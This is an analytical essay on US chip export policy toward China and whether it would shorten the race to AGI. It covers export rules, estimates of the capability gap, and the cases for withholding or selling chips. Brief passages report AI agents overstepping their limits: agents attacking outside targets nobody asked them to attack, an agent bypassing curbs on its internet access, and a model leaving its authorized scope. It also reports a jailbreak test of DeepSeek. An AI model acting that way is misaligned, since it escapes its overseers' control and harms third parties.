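# Whether American Support for Chinese AI Would Shorten the Race to AGI

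## What American support would consist of, and what a shorter race could mean

American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier models. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Developers in both countries depend heavily on chips that American firms design. This gives the US government some control over the pace of Chinese progress, because it can allow or restrict Chinese developers' access to the computing power, or compute, they need to train and run their models.

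Analysts disagree about how to use this control. Some would withhold chips so that American developers keep a lead and can spend part of it on safety. Others would sell them so that Chinese industry keeps relying on American suppliers. A third group would accept parity, where neither country has a meaningful lead, because two equal rivals might find it easier to stop together. All of them make claims about how long the race will last, but they don't all mean the same thing by the length of the race.

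### Three senses of "shorter"

A shorter race to AGI can mean an earlier arrival, in which someone builds the first AGI sooner, whatever the country. It can also mean an earlier end, in which the rivalry stops sooner, by agreement or by one side's victory. People sometimes also call a race "close" or "short" when they mean a narrower gap. The gap, or American lead, is the number of months Chinese models take to match the capability of the best American models.

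An example with invented dates shows how the race could become shorter in one sense but not another. Suppose an American company is on course to build AGI in January 2030 and a Chinese company is on course to match it seven months later, in August. Washington then approves large chip sales, and the Chinese company builds AGI in April instead. The gap falls to three months, but the first AGI still arrives in January. Chinese developers would have to gain more than seven months before their own progress moved that date. The smaller gap also doesn't determine when the rivalry ends. Two governments with near-equal systems in the spring of 2030 might sign a treaty that summer or compete for another decade.

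The result depends on the American company keeping to its schedule. If the company speeds up because its rival is closer, it might finish in October 2029, and the chip sales would have brought AGI forward. If the exported chips would otherwise have gone to the American company, it might slip to March 2030, and the sales would have delayed AGI. The effect of withholding chips is also uncertain, because a lead of twelve months instead of seven does not by itself delay AGI.

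American officials mostly talk about their country's lead over China. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that wants developers to make AI systems safe before they build stronger ones, quotes David Sacks in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts. It is less clear whether the Chinese government sees the same race. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices and are not pursuing AGI as such, though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. If he is right, a policy that changes the American lead may matter a good deal to Chinese companies but less to the government,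 which would have to sign an agreement.

### How American decisions reach Chinese developers

There are seven main channels.

- Chip sales are the most direct. Nvidia or AMD ships processors to a buyer in China, provided that the Commerce Department grants a licence.
- Remote access means renting chips that stand in a data centre in another country. A Chinese company can pay for computing time in Malaysia, train a model there and never own or import a chip.
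- Chipmaking machines affect how many chips China can produce for itself. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch firm ASML makes and which print the finest circuit patterns. As Chan explains, they get by with older equipment that spoils more chips and raises the cost of each one.
- Investment by American funds can give Chinese AI companies money for chips and staff, and Washington can restrict it. Chan lists limited capital, next to the chip controls, among the things that hold Chinese start-ups back.
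- Joint research and talent work in both directions. A shared project can carry American know-how to China, while a Chinese researcher who settles in California strengthens American laboratories; according to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work.
- Published models help everyone who downloads them. An American company that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can run and alter, releases it to Chinese developers too, although most of the best American models remain closed.
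- Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that Chinese laboratories do this to their models through disguised accounts (the three companies compete with the laboratories they accuse), so the American decision here is mostly about how tightly to guard access.

Smuggling is another channel. Washington doesn't permit it, but decides how much effort to put into detecting it. The Commerce Department had eight export-control officers posted around the world in 2025 and expects to have twenty by the end of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

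There is no known American programme to fund Chinese AI. "Support" in this debate therefore means that the government lets American companies sell, rent out, finance or publish something it could have stopped. The alternative is to restrict these activities, and the open question is how much to restrict them.

The channels also differ in how easily Washington can withdraw its support. A chip in Shanghai keeps working for years after a licence lapses, and nobody can recall published parameters. Rented compute is far easier to cut off. Mint reports that some operators in Southeast Asia wrote contracts with Chinese customers that let them end the service if American rules changed. If Washington wanted to offer China compute as part of a bargain and keep the power to withdraw it, it would have reason to prefer renting to selling. American policy in 2026 has moved the other way.

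### American export rules from 2022 to 2026

The current export controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted the sale to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. BIS strengthened both restrictions on 17 October 2023. It later summarized their purpose as limiting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage. The official text on equipment, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register, the government's gazette, on 25 October. Accounts of these rules give conflicting dates because release, publication and entry into force often fall on different days.

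The 2023 revision stopped Nvidia and others from selling chips designed to fall just below the earlier performance limits, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts. It also required a licence for shipments to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips were going elsewhere. BIS turned to chipmaking machines again in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). A "direct product" rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, so it can bind a factory in Asia or Europe.

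In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a control on the parameters of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, days before the framework was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and no replacement followed for eighteen months.

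Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent remote access to the same chips elsewhere, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed a licence to ship chips to the foreign offices and subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026). That requirement did not cover a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese one.

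In December 2025 President Trump made direct sales easier by allowing Nvidia to sell China its H200, an advanced chip though not the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had applied a "presumption of denial", refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. It now decides case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, if the exporter certifies that several conditions are met. Sales must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

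The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, so a firm that has delivered 600,000 units to US customers could send at most 300,000. BIS presents the rule as a way to preserve American superiority, and the cap fits that description better than an open market would. It is harder to explain why the presumption of denial still covers Chinese companies' sites outside China. As a result, a Beijing company has a better chance of a licence for H200s in its home city than for the same chips in its own data centre in Singapore.

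The newest rule, which concerns renting, was announced by BIS (2026) on 15 November 2026 as an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented. Press reports, such as Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), often say 16 November, the day the government put the text on public display. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027.

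Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is a low limit, because the largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Operators can't avoid it by spreading a customer's compute over several linked sites, because BIS counts those sites together.

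Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts compute used only to recommend products or content, such as ranking videos in an app. This exemption may be awkward to apply, since ByteDance and Alibaba run large commercial services and also develop advanced models.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement with its own exception. The rule also rescinds the January 2025 framework, including its control on the parameters of closed models.

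The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS now maintains that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rules always covered chips in a third country whose main remote user was Chinese, which would make some past rentals violations. But BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS had also backed a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, and a court might well ask why it needed the bill if it already had that authority. For now operators have to assume that the rule holds, and one Dubai-based company with Chinese business abandoned a land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

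Within one year, Washington made it easier to sell good chips to China but harder to rent them out. The question of whether "American policy" speeds up Chinese AI therefore needs to specify which policy.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. In the newest direct comparison, 80,000 Hours wrote in late 2026 that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Researchers in both countries also put the gap at roughly six months, according to the Wall Street Journal report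 in Mint.

Other figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open software, reached a similar figure in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Chinese companies publish most of their best models and American companies mostly don't, so this lag is a fair but imperfect proxy for the gap between the countries.

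On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the leading open model in this field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A country can be further behind in hacking than in mathematics, and the two lags may not move together.

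Estimates of the gap in percentages look far more dramatic. Stanford's annual AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the underlying scores on a test called LiveBench as 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the best Chinese model scored 47 points against 65 for the best American one, a shortfall of 28%. New American models had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis had changed its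 method, but differences between the tests probably explain much of the contrast.

A score difference means little without knowing how hard the test is. When two models both answer most of the questions correctly, a gap of a few points can hide a large difference on harder work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge old and new models by one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. All models seem to have caught up on an ageing test, so the percentages are weak evidence of parity. Lags in months are more useful, though they have a problem of their own.

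Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom exactly matches an earlier American model's score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag despite this. In another invented example, the American frontier stands at 140 points in January and jumps to 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in September. Counting from the nearest American model below that score gives a lag of eight months, which is too long, while counting from the nearest one above gives two months, which is too short. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, draws a smooth line through the American scores. That line passes 145 in April, which gives a lag of five months.

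Someone could use Epoch AI's figures to argue for a smaller or larger gap without misreporting them. The four-month lag of open models corresponded to an average difference of 8 points on Epoch's index. But Epoch also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right, because the frontier moves in jumps and may have been above its trend early in 2026.

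The same trend line shows that the difference in ability between American and Chinese models can grow when progress speeds up, even if China stays exactly seven months behind. Epoch gives a pace of only 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before they answer. A seven-month lag amounts to 3.5 points at that pace and about 8 points at the present pace, which is more than double.

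These measures also all depend on models that outsiders can test, and a company may keep a stronger one for its own use. Developers' claims need checking too. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it described the model as comparable to the best American ones. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it probably the most capable Chinese model, but responded to the company's comparison by citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

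The most defensible single estimate of the gap in late 2026 is about six months, but it may soon be out of date. The Wall Street Journal expects the November rule to widen the gap, and Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate of nine months if American companies also curb distillation. That forecast deserves some caution because the same article presents Epoch's result for cyber tasks as if it described intelligence in general. The rule had been in force for barely a week when the article appeared, and Chinese companies' existing rentals could continue into February, so benchmark scores published by then could show very little about the rule's effect.

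## The case for withholding chips to keep a lead for safety

With a lead of about six months, an American company that finds a serious fault in its newest model has little time to study it before a Chinese company builds an equally capable one. Supporters of withholding chips want to lengthen that lead. They argue that building the best models depends on compute, and that export controls keep most of it from Chinese developers. With a longer lead, they say, American developers could slow down at the most dangerous moment and still reach AGI first. The US government would also have more bargaining power, and no authoritarian government would have the strongest systems before a democracy did.

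The fullest recent version of this argument is *2028* (2026), published in May by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It contrasts a future in which American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months in 2028 with one in which they lead by only a few months. Feith (2026), who also wants tighter controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that, judging by recent news of smuggling and loopholes, vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had gotten past the rules.

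Anthropic has a financial interest in limiting Chinese compute. Chinese models often cost less than American ones, and the limits would weaken those competitors whether or not they made AI safer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company is preparing to go public and is winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic's estimates therefore need more checking than a disinterested party's would, though its financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

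### From chips to months of lead

According to Anthropic, most of the improvement in AI over the past decade or more came from using more compute. Companies also need chips to run finished models for their customers, so a shortage limits both their research and their service. Anthropic argues that having more chips is an advantage even if Chinese engineers learn to do more with less, because engineers find efficient methods by running experiments that use chips, and a better method helps most where there are more chips to apply it to. This advantage should grow as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems need compute too.

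In early 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap models had surprised many Americans, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they fit an existing trend. The cost of reaching a given level of quality was already falling roughly fourfold a year, he said in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. Companies with more money benefit from the same savings and use them to train stronger models.

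Anthropic argues that the controls work, citing executives at leading Chinese laboratories who name compute as a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. It thinks these laboratories have stayed close to their American rivals by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. The November 2026 rule on remote access met one of the company's main requests, but the January rule on the H200 went against its position. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei compared exporting that chip to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

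Anthropic believes that if policymakers stop both the evasion of chip controls and the distillation, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It doesn't show how it arrived at this range, which is two to four times the present gap. Most of the range is also beyond the widest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

In the 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, a rule of thumb that would produce the same figure. But by his count the United States already had ten times as much compute as China, and Epoch's average gap is seven months, so something other than chips has been helping Chinese developers. If it is distillation, as Anthropic believes, chip controls alone probably won't produce a lead of a year or more.

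A lead can also shrink quickly. In written answers after a June 2025 hearing (US Congress, 2025), Anthropic estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which Anthropic thinks it probably obtained before the October 2023 rules took effect. This supports tighter rules, since chips that the old rules didn't block seem to have cut the lead by a year. It also makes "lock in" sound optimistic, because the 18-month lead was in the middle of Anthropic's target range and one release cut it by two thirds.

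### What developers would do with the time

Leopold Aschenbrenner linked a lead to safety in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on aligning very capable systems, which means getting them to pursue the goals people intend. He now runs an AI investment fund of more than $1.5 billion, according to a course guide from Aalborg University. *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains that he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that systems far beyond human ability would follow about a year later. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

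During that year, alignment would be both hardest and most urgent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes and then criticizes Aschenbrenner's remedy, a healthy lead that would give the United States "the ability to 'cash in' parts of the lead, if necessary". Developers could, for example, put extra work into alignment while the explosion was under way. If a Chinese laboratory were only weeks behind, developers would have to choose between that work and staying ahead.

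More than two years later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack is known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company they broke into. Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Present models can do both, and he thinks even "an extra year or two" of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

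Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he is not asking anyone to stop training models. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where laws hinder such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

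In the essay, Amodei also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to act against smuggling and remote access, as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. For Amodei, slowing American AI depends on holding back Chinese AI. He concedes, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

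A developer that wants to delay reaching some level of capability by a year and still be first needs a lead of at least a year. Stopping for twelve months would use up a year of lead, and so would working at half speed for twenty-four. Today's lead would therefore allow about six months of delay. Amodei's "extra year or two" would use up the entire lead that Anthropic hopes to have in 2028, leaving nothing for the bargaining power and military advantage that the company also expects from it.

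The lead might last longer than this calculation suggests. If Chinese laboratories rely on distillation as much as Anthropic thinks, they would also slow down once American companies released fewer new models for them to copy. But Chinese companies might also use the time to obtain more chips.

### Why supplying China might make the race more dangerous

If Washington let China buy more chips, the gap would narrow, and supporters of controls expect that American companies would speed up in response. Anthropic warns that in a "neck-and-neck" race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Governments would also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. AGI would then arrive earlier, after less safety work. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, cite a similar warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials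 might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival.

The mechanism is plausible, and game theorists have tried to model it. But Anthropic gives no example of an American company skipping a test because of a Chinese release, though R1 was an obvious case to check.

Supporters also worry about how Chinese laboratories would handle stronger models. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations. None had disclosed tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of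 overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In April 2026, an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse weapons-related requests far more often than the best American models. Safeguards are also less effective in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

Most of this evidence dates from 2025, and all of it predates Kimi K3. It is fairly good evidence that Chinese models have been easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence about loss of control, the danger that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to use the lead to address. The best-known loss-of-control failure of 2026 happened at an American company, OpenAI. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He presents them as a reason for American companies to slow down, which is consistent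 with his case for keeping a lead, but they weaken the idea that the race is safe as long as the American side stays in front.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

The safety argument depends on American developers using a longer lead to slow down, and this assumption is its weakest step. Developers could just as easily use the lead to get further ahead, and controls on China do nothing by themselves to make them choose safety.

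Some evidence for this case comes from 2026, when American companies held back while they were ahead of China. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the Hugging Face incident it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

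In September, after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

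These were real sacrifices by companies with a lot of revenue at stake. They are weaker evidence about the lead over China, because the companies were reacting to accidents and the August pauses lasted only weeks. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have behaved differently with a Chinese competitor one month behind. But it paused while Anthropic, about that close a competitor, was pursuing the same customers, which suggests that a close race doesn't rule out caution, at least between two companies in the same country.

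American companies can coordinate more easily with each other than with Chinese ones, and one government could bind them all. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal within days, and that OpenAI agreed to admit independent evaluators too. Alberto takes the optimistic view that the West can already slow down without losing its lead, because China is so far behind. With a six-month gap, that holds for a short slowdown but not a long one.

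Anthropic once promised to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it revised the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the case for withholding chips quite well, since at least one major developer has put in writing that its willingness to pause depends on having a lead. But the competitor might be OpenAI or Google, and export controls won't give Anthropic a lead over them. The revision also shows that a company may weaken a safety promise when it feels its competitors getting closer.

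The cost of safety measures depends heavily on the kind of measure. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates it for the rules American legislators were debating in 2025, which required large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He puts the testing at perhaps $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1% of the total. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the full cost of compliance to about 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. An American model that could have been 10 times as large as the best Chinese one would then be about 9.8 times as large.

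Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. If the relation is logarithmic, losing 2% of compute to safety rules would shorten that lead by three to six days. Large chip exports could cut the compute advantage to about twofold, according to a think-tank projection it cites, which would leave a lead of only four to seven months. Chip sales could therefore shorten the lead far more than safety rules would, so it makes little sense to oppose the rules because of China while supporting the sales. Astral Codex Ten adds that some safety rules might even lengthen the lead, because better security at data centres keeps out Chinese spies and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

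The estimate counters the claim that the United States doesn't have time for any safety rules. It also reveals a gap in the case for a long lead, because nobody needs 12 months for measures that take six days. A lead that long matters for safety only if a developer deliberately puts off building a more capable model for months, and no company has yet committed to that.

The US government has been less willing than the companies to slow down. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. Later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). He and Amodei both want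 to stay ahead of China, but Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down. If that remains American policy, stronger export controls would secure the lead but not the safety that is supposed to justify it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, does little to change this. The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI. An auditor could perhaps tell the public that a company was moving too fast, but would have no power to make the company wait.

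Amodei has since asked for something stronger. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his second essay, published on 30 November, whose proposals for legislation include a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. A binding limit would make the weak step much more credible, because companies that lose customers when they wait would no longer decide whether to slow down. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

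Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that even a lead used well would be too short. He works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. The group thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". It would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei argues in the new essay that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

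They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A lead of 12 to 24 months could be enough if alignment takes a year, but if it takes ten, no plausible chip policy would provide enough time and only an agreement with China could. Lifland still doesn't reject withholding chips. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, his group would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and to try to slow China down to gain more time.

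### Dangers of American dominance

Rendall and colleagues see further dangers even if the United States gained a long lead and used it well for alignment. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could let a Chinese government make totalitarian rule permanent. The three critics find that fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. They also doubt that Washington would use its position to build an international safety regime, as Aschenbrenner hoped, because the Trump administration has shown so little concern for alignment.

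Anthropic says elected governments should be responsible for such systems, and points to what the Chinese state already does with AI, including censorship and mass surveillance in Xinjiang. Amodei argued in January 2026 that so much power will end up "under the control of one country or another", according to Analytics India Magazine. For someone who accepts that, the comparison with Beijing settles which country it should be. But neither statement explains what would restrain an American president who controlled the only superintelligence, so the objection stands even for readers who would much rather see the United States win.

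Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a lead in models would bring such power. He asks how a small advantage in AI turns into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also count, and why the United States should expect to control a system strong enough to make all of those irrelevant. Anthropic partly agrees. It ranks model capability first but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and army. This makes a lead in models less decisive for either country.

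A long lead might also frighten Beijing into attacking. States have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumed too easily that China would stand by. They don't think such a war is likely, since both countries have nuclear weapons and politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The risk would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly, which is when Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to slow down and use its lead. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a large advantage to deter aggression. It's possible that a lead would deter an attack in ordinary years but provoke one in a crisis.

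*Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps bring that contest about. Rendall and colleagues, like Chan, doubt that China is racing yet, but they think it might start if Americans insist that it is. Anthropic replies that official statements in both capitals already describe a competition. Those statements describe competition in AI generally, which doesn't show that the Chinese government is pursuing superintelligence.

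Anthropic expects talks on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage, and Amodei makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last step of his plan. This claim about bargaining power has had a small test. KPBS reports that when Amodei's essay appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Public anger doesn't prove that pressure fails, and the two governments agreed later that month to hold talks on AI, with the main export controls still in force.

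China can also apply pressure, because it controls much of the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles, drones and other advanced products. It has restricted rare earth exports before. According to NDTV, this is one reason Washington has held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components.

Withholding chips to keep a lead is also hard to combine with bargaining. Washington could relax the controls in return for inspections or a joint limit on training, for example. But supporters of withholding want the largest possible lead and regard chip sales as a grave mistake, so their policy leaves Washington very little to offer. Washington could still threaten to tighten the controls, though that threat weakens as China buys fewer American chips.

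## The case for selling chips to keep China dependent

Washington can threaten to cut off Chinese companies only while they still buy American chips. Supporters of sales argue that if China can't get American chips, it will build its own. Chinese money would then pay for research at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, instead of at Nvidia, and Chinese programmers would learn to write for Huawei's hardware. After some years, the United States would have lost both the market and its leverage. Supporters would rather sell China good chips, keep the best ones for American customers and retain the option of cutting off supply.

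Few supporters of chip sales hold every part of this argument. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, talked mostly about substitutes and software. Trump administration officials have stressed Huawei's market share. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, worries more about war and lost chances to cooperate on safety. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the toughest controls made sense only if superintelligence was close. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, offers the most coherent version. He would sell China chips but not the machines for making them.

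Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips to China. Jensen Huang estimated that China's AI chip market could reach $50 billion by 2026, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that his lobbying helped reopen that market and that his resignation after a personal scandal removed the most influential corporate voice on the issue.

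### How a ban could strengthen Huawei

Jensen Huang said in an interview that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero under the controls (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the policy had sped up China's chip industry, because buyers who can't get the better product buy the only one available. Huawei's chips are weaker, but Huang thinks Chinese companies can make up the difference by connecting more of them, since China has plenty of cheap electricity.

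The administration adopted this reasoning. David Sacks said in July 2025 that selling China older chips could "deprive Huawei" of market share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

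The claim about American research budgets is the weakest part of the case. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and will drain their research for a decade. But customers based in China provided only about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, Observer reports, and the company had plenty of money. Makers of chipmaking equipment had warned of a "death spiral", yet the first two years of controls were very good for their business, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics. Huawei's gains from a protected home market probably matter more than Nvidia's losses.

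Huang's argument about software is stronger. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its software platform, and code tuned for one make of chip often runs badly on another. Huang says half of the world's AI developers are in China. He argues that if they tune their models for Huawei's chips and publish them, companies in India or the Middle East that download the models will buy Chinese hardware because the models run best on it.

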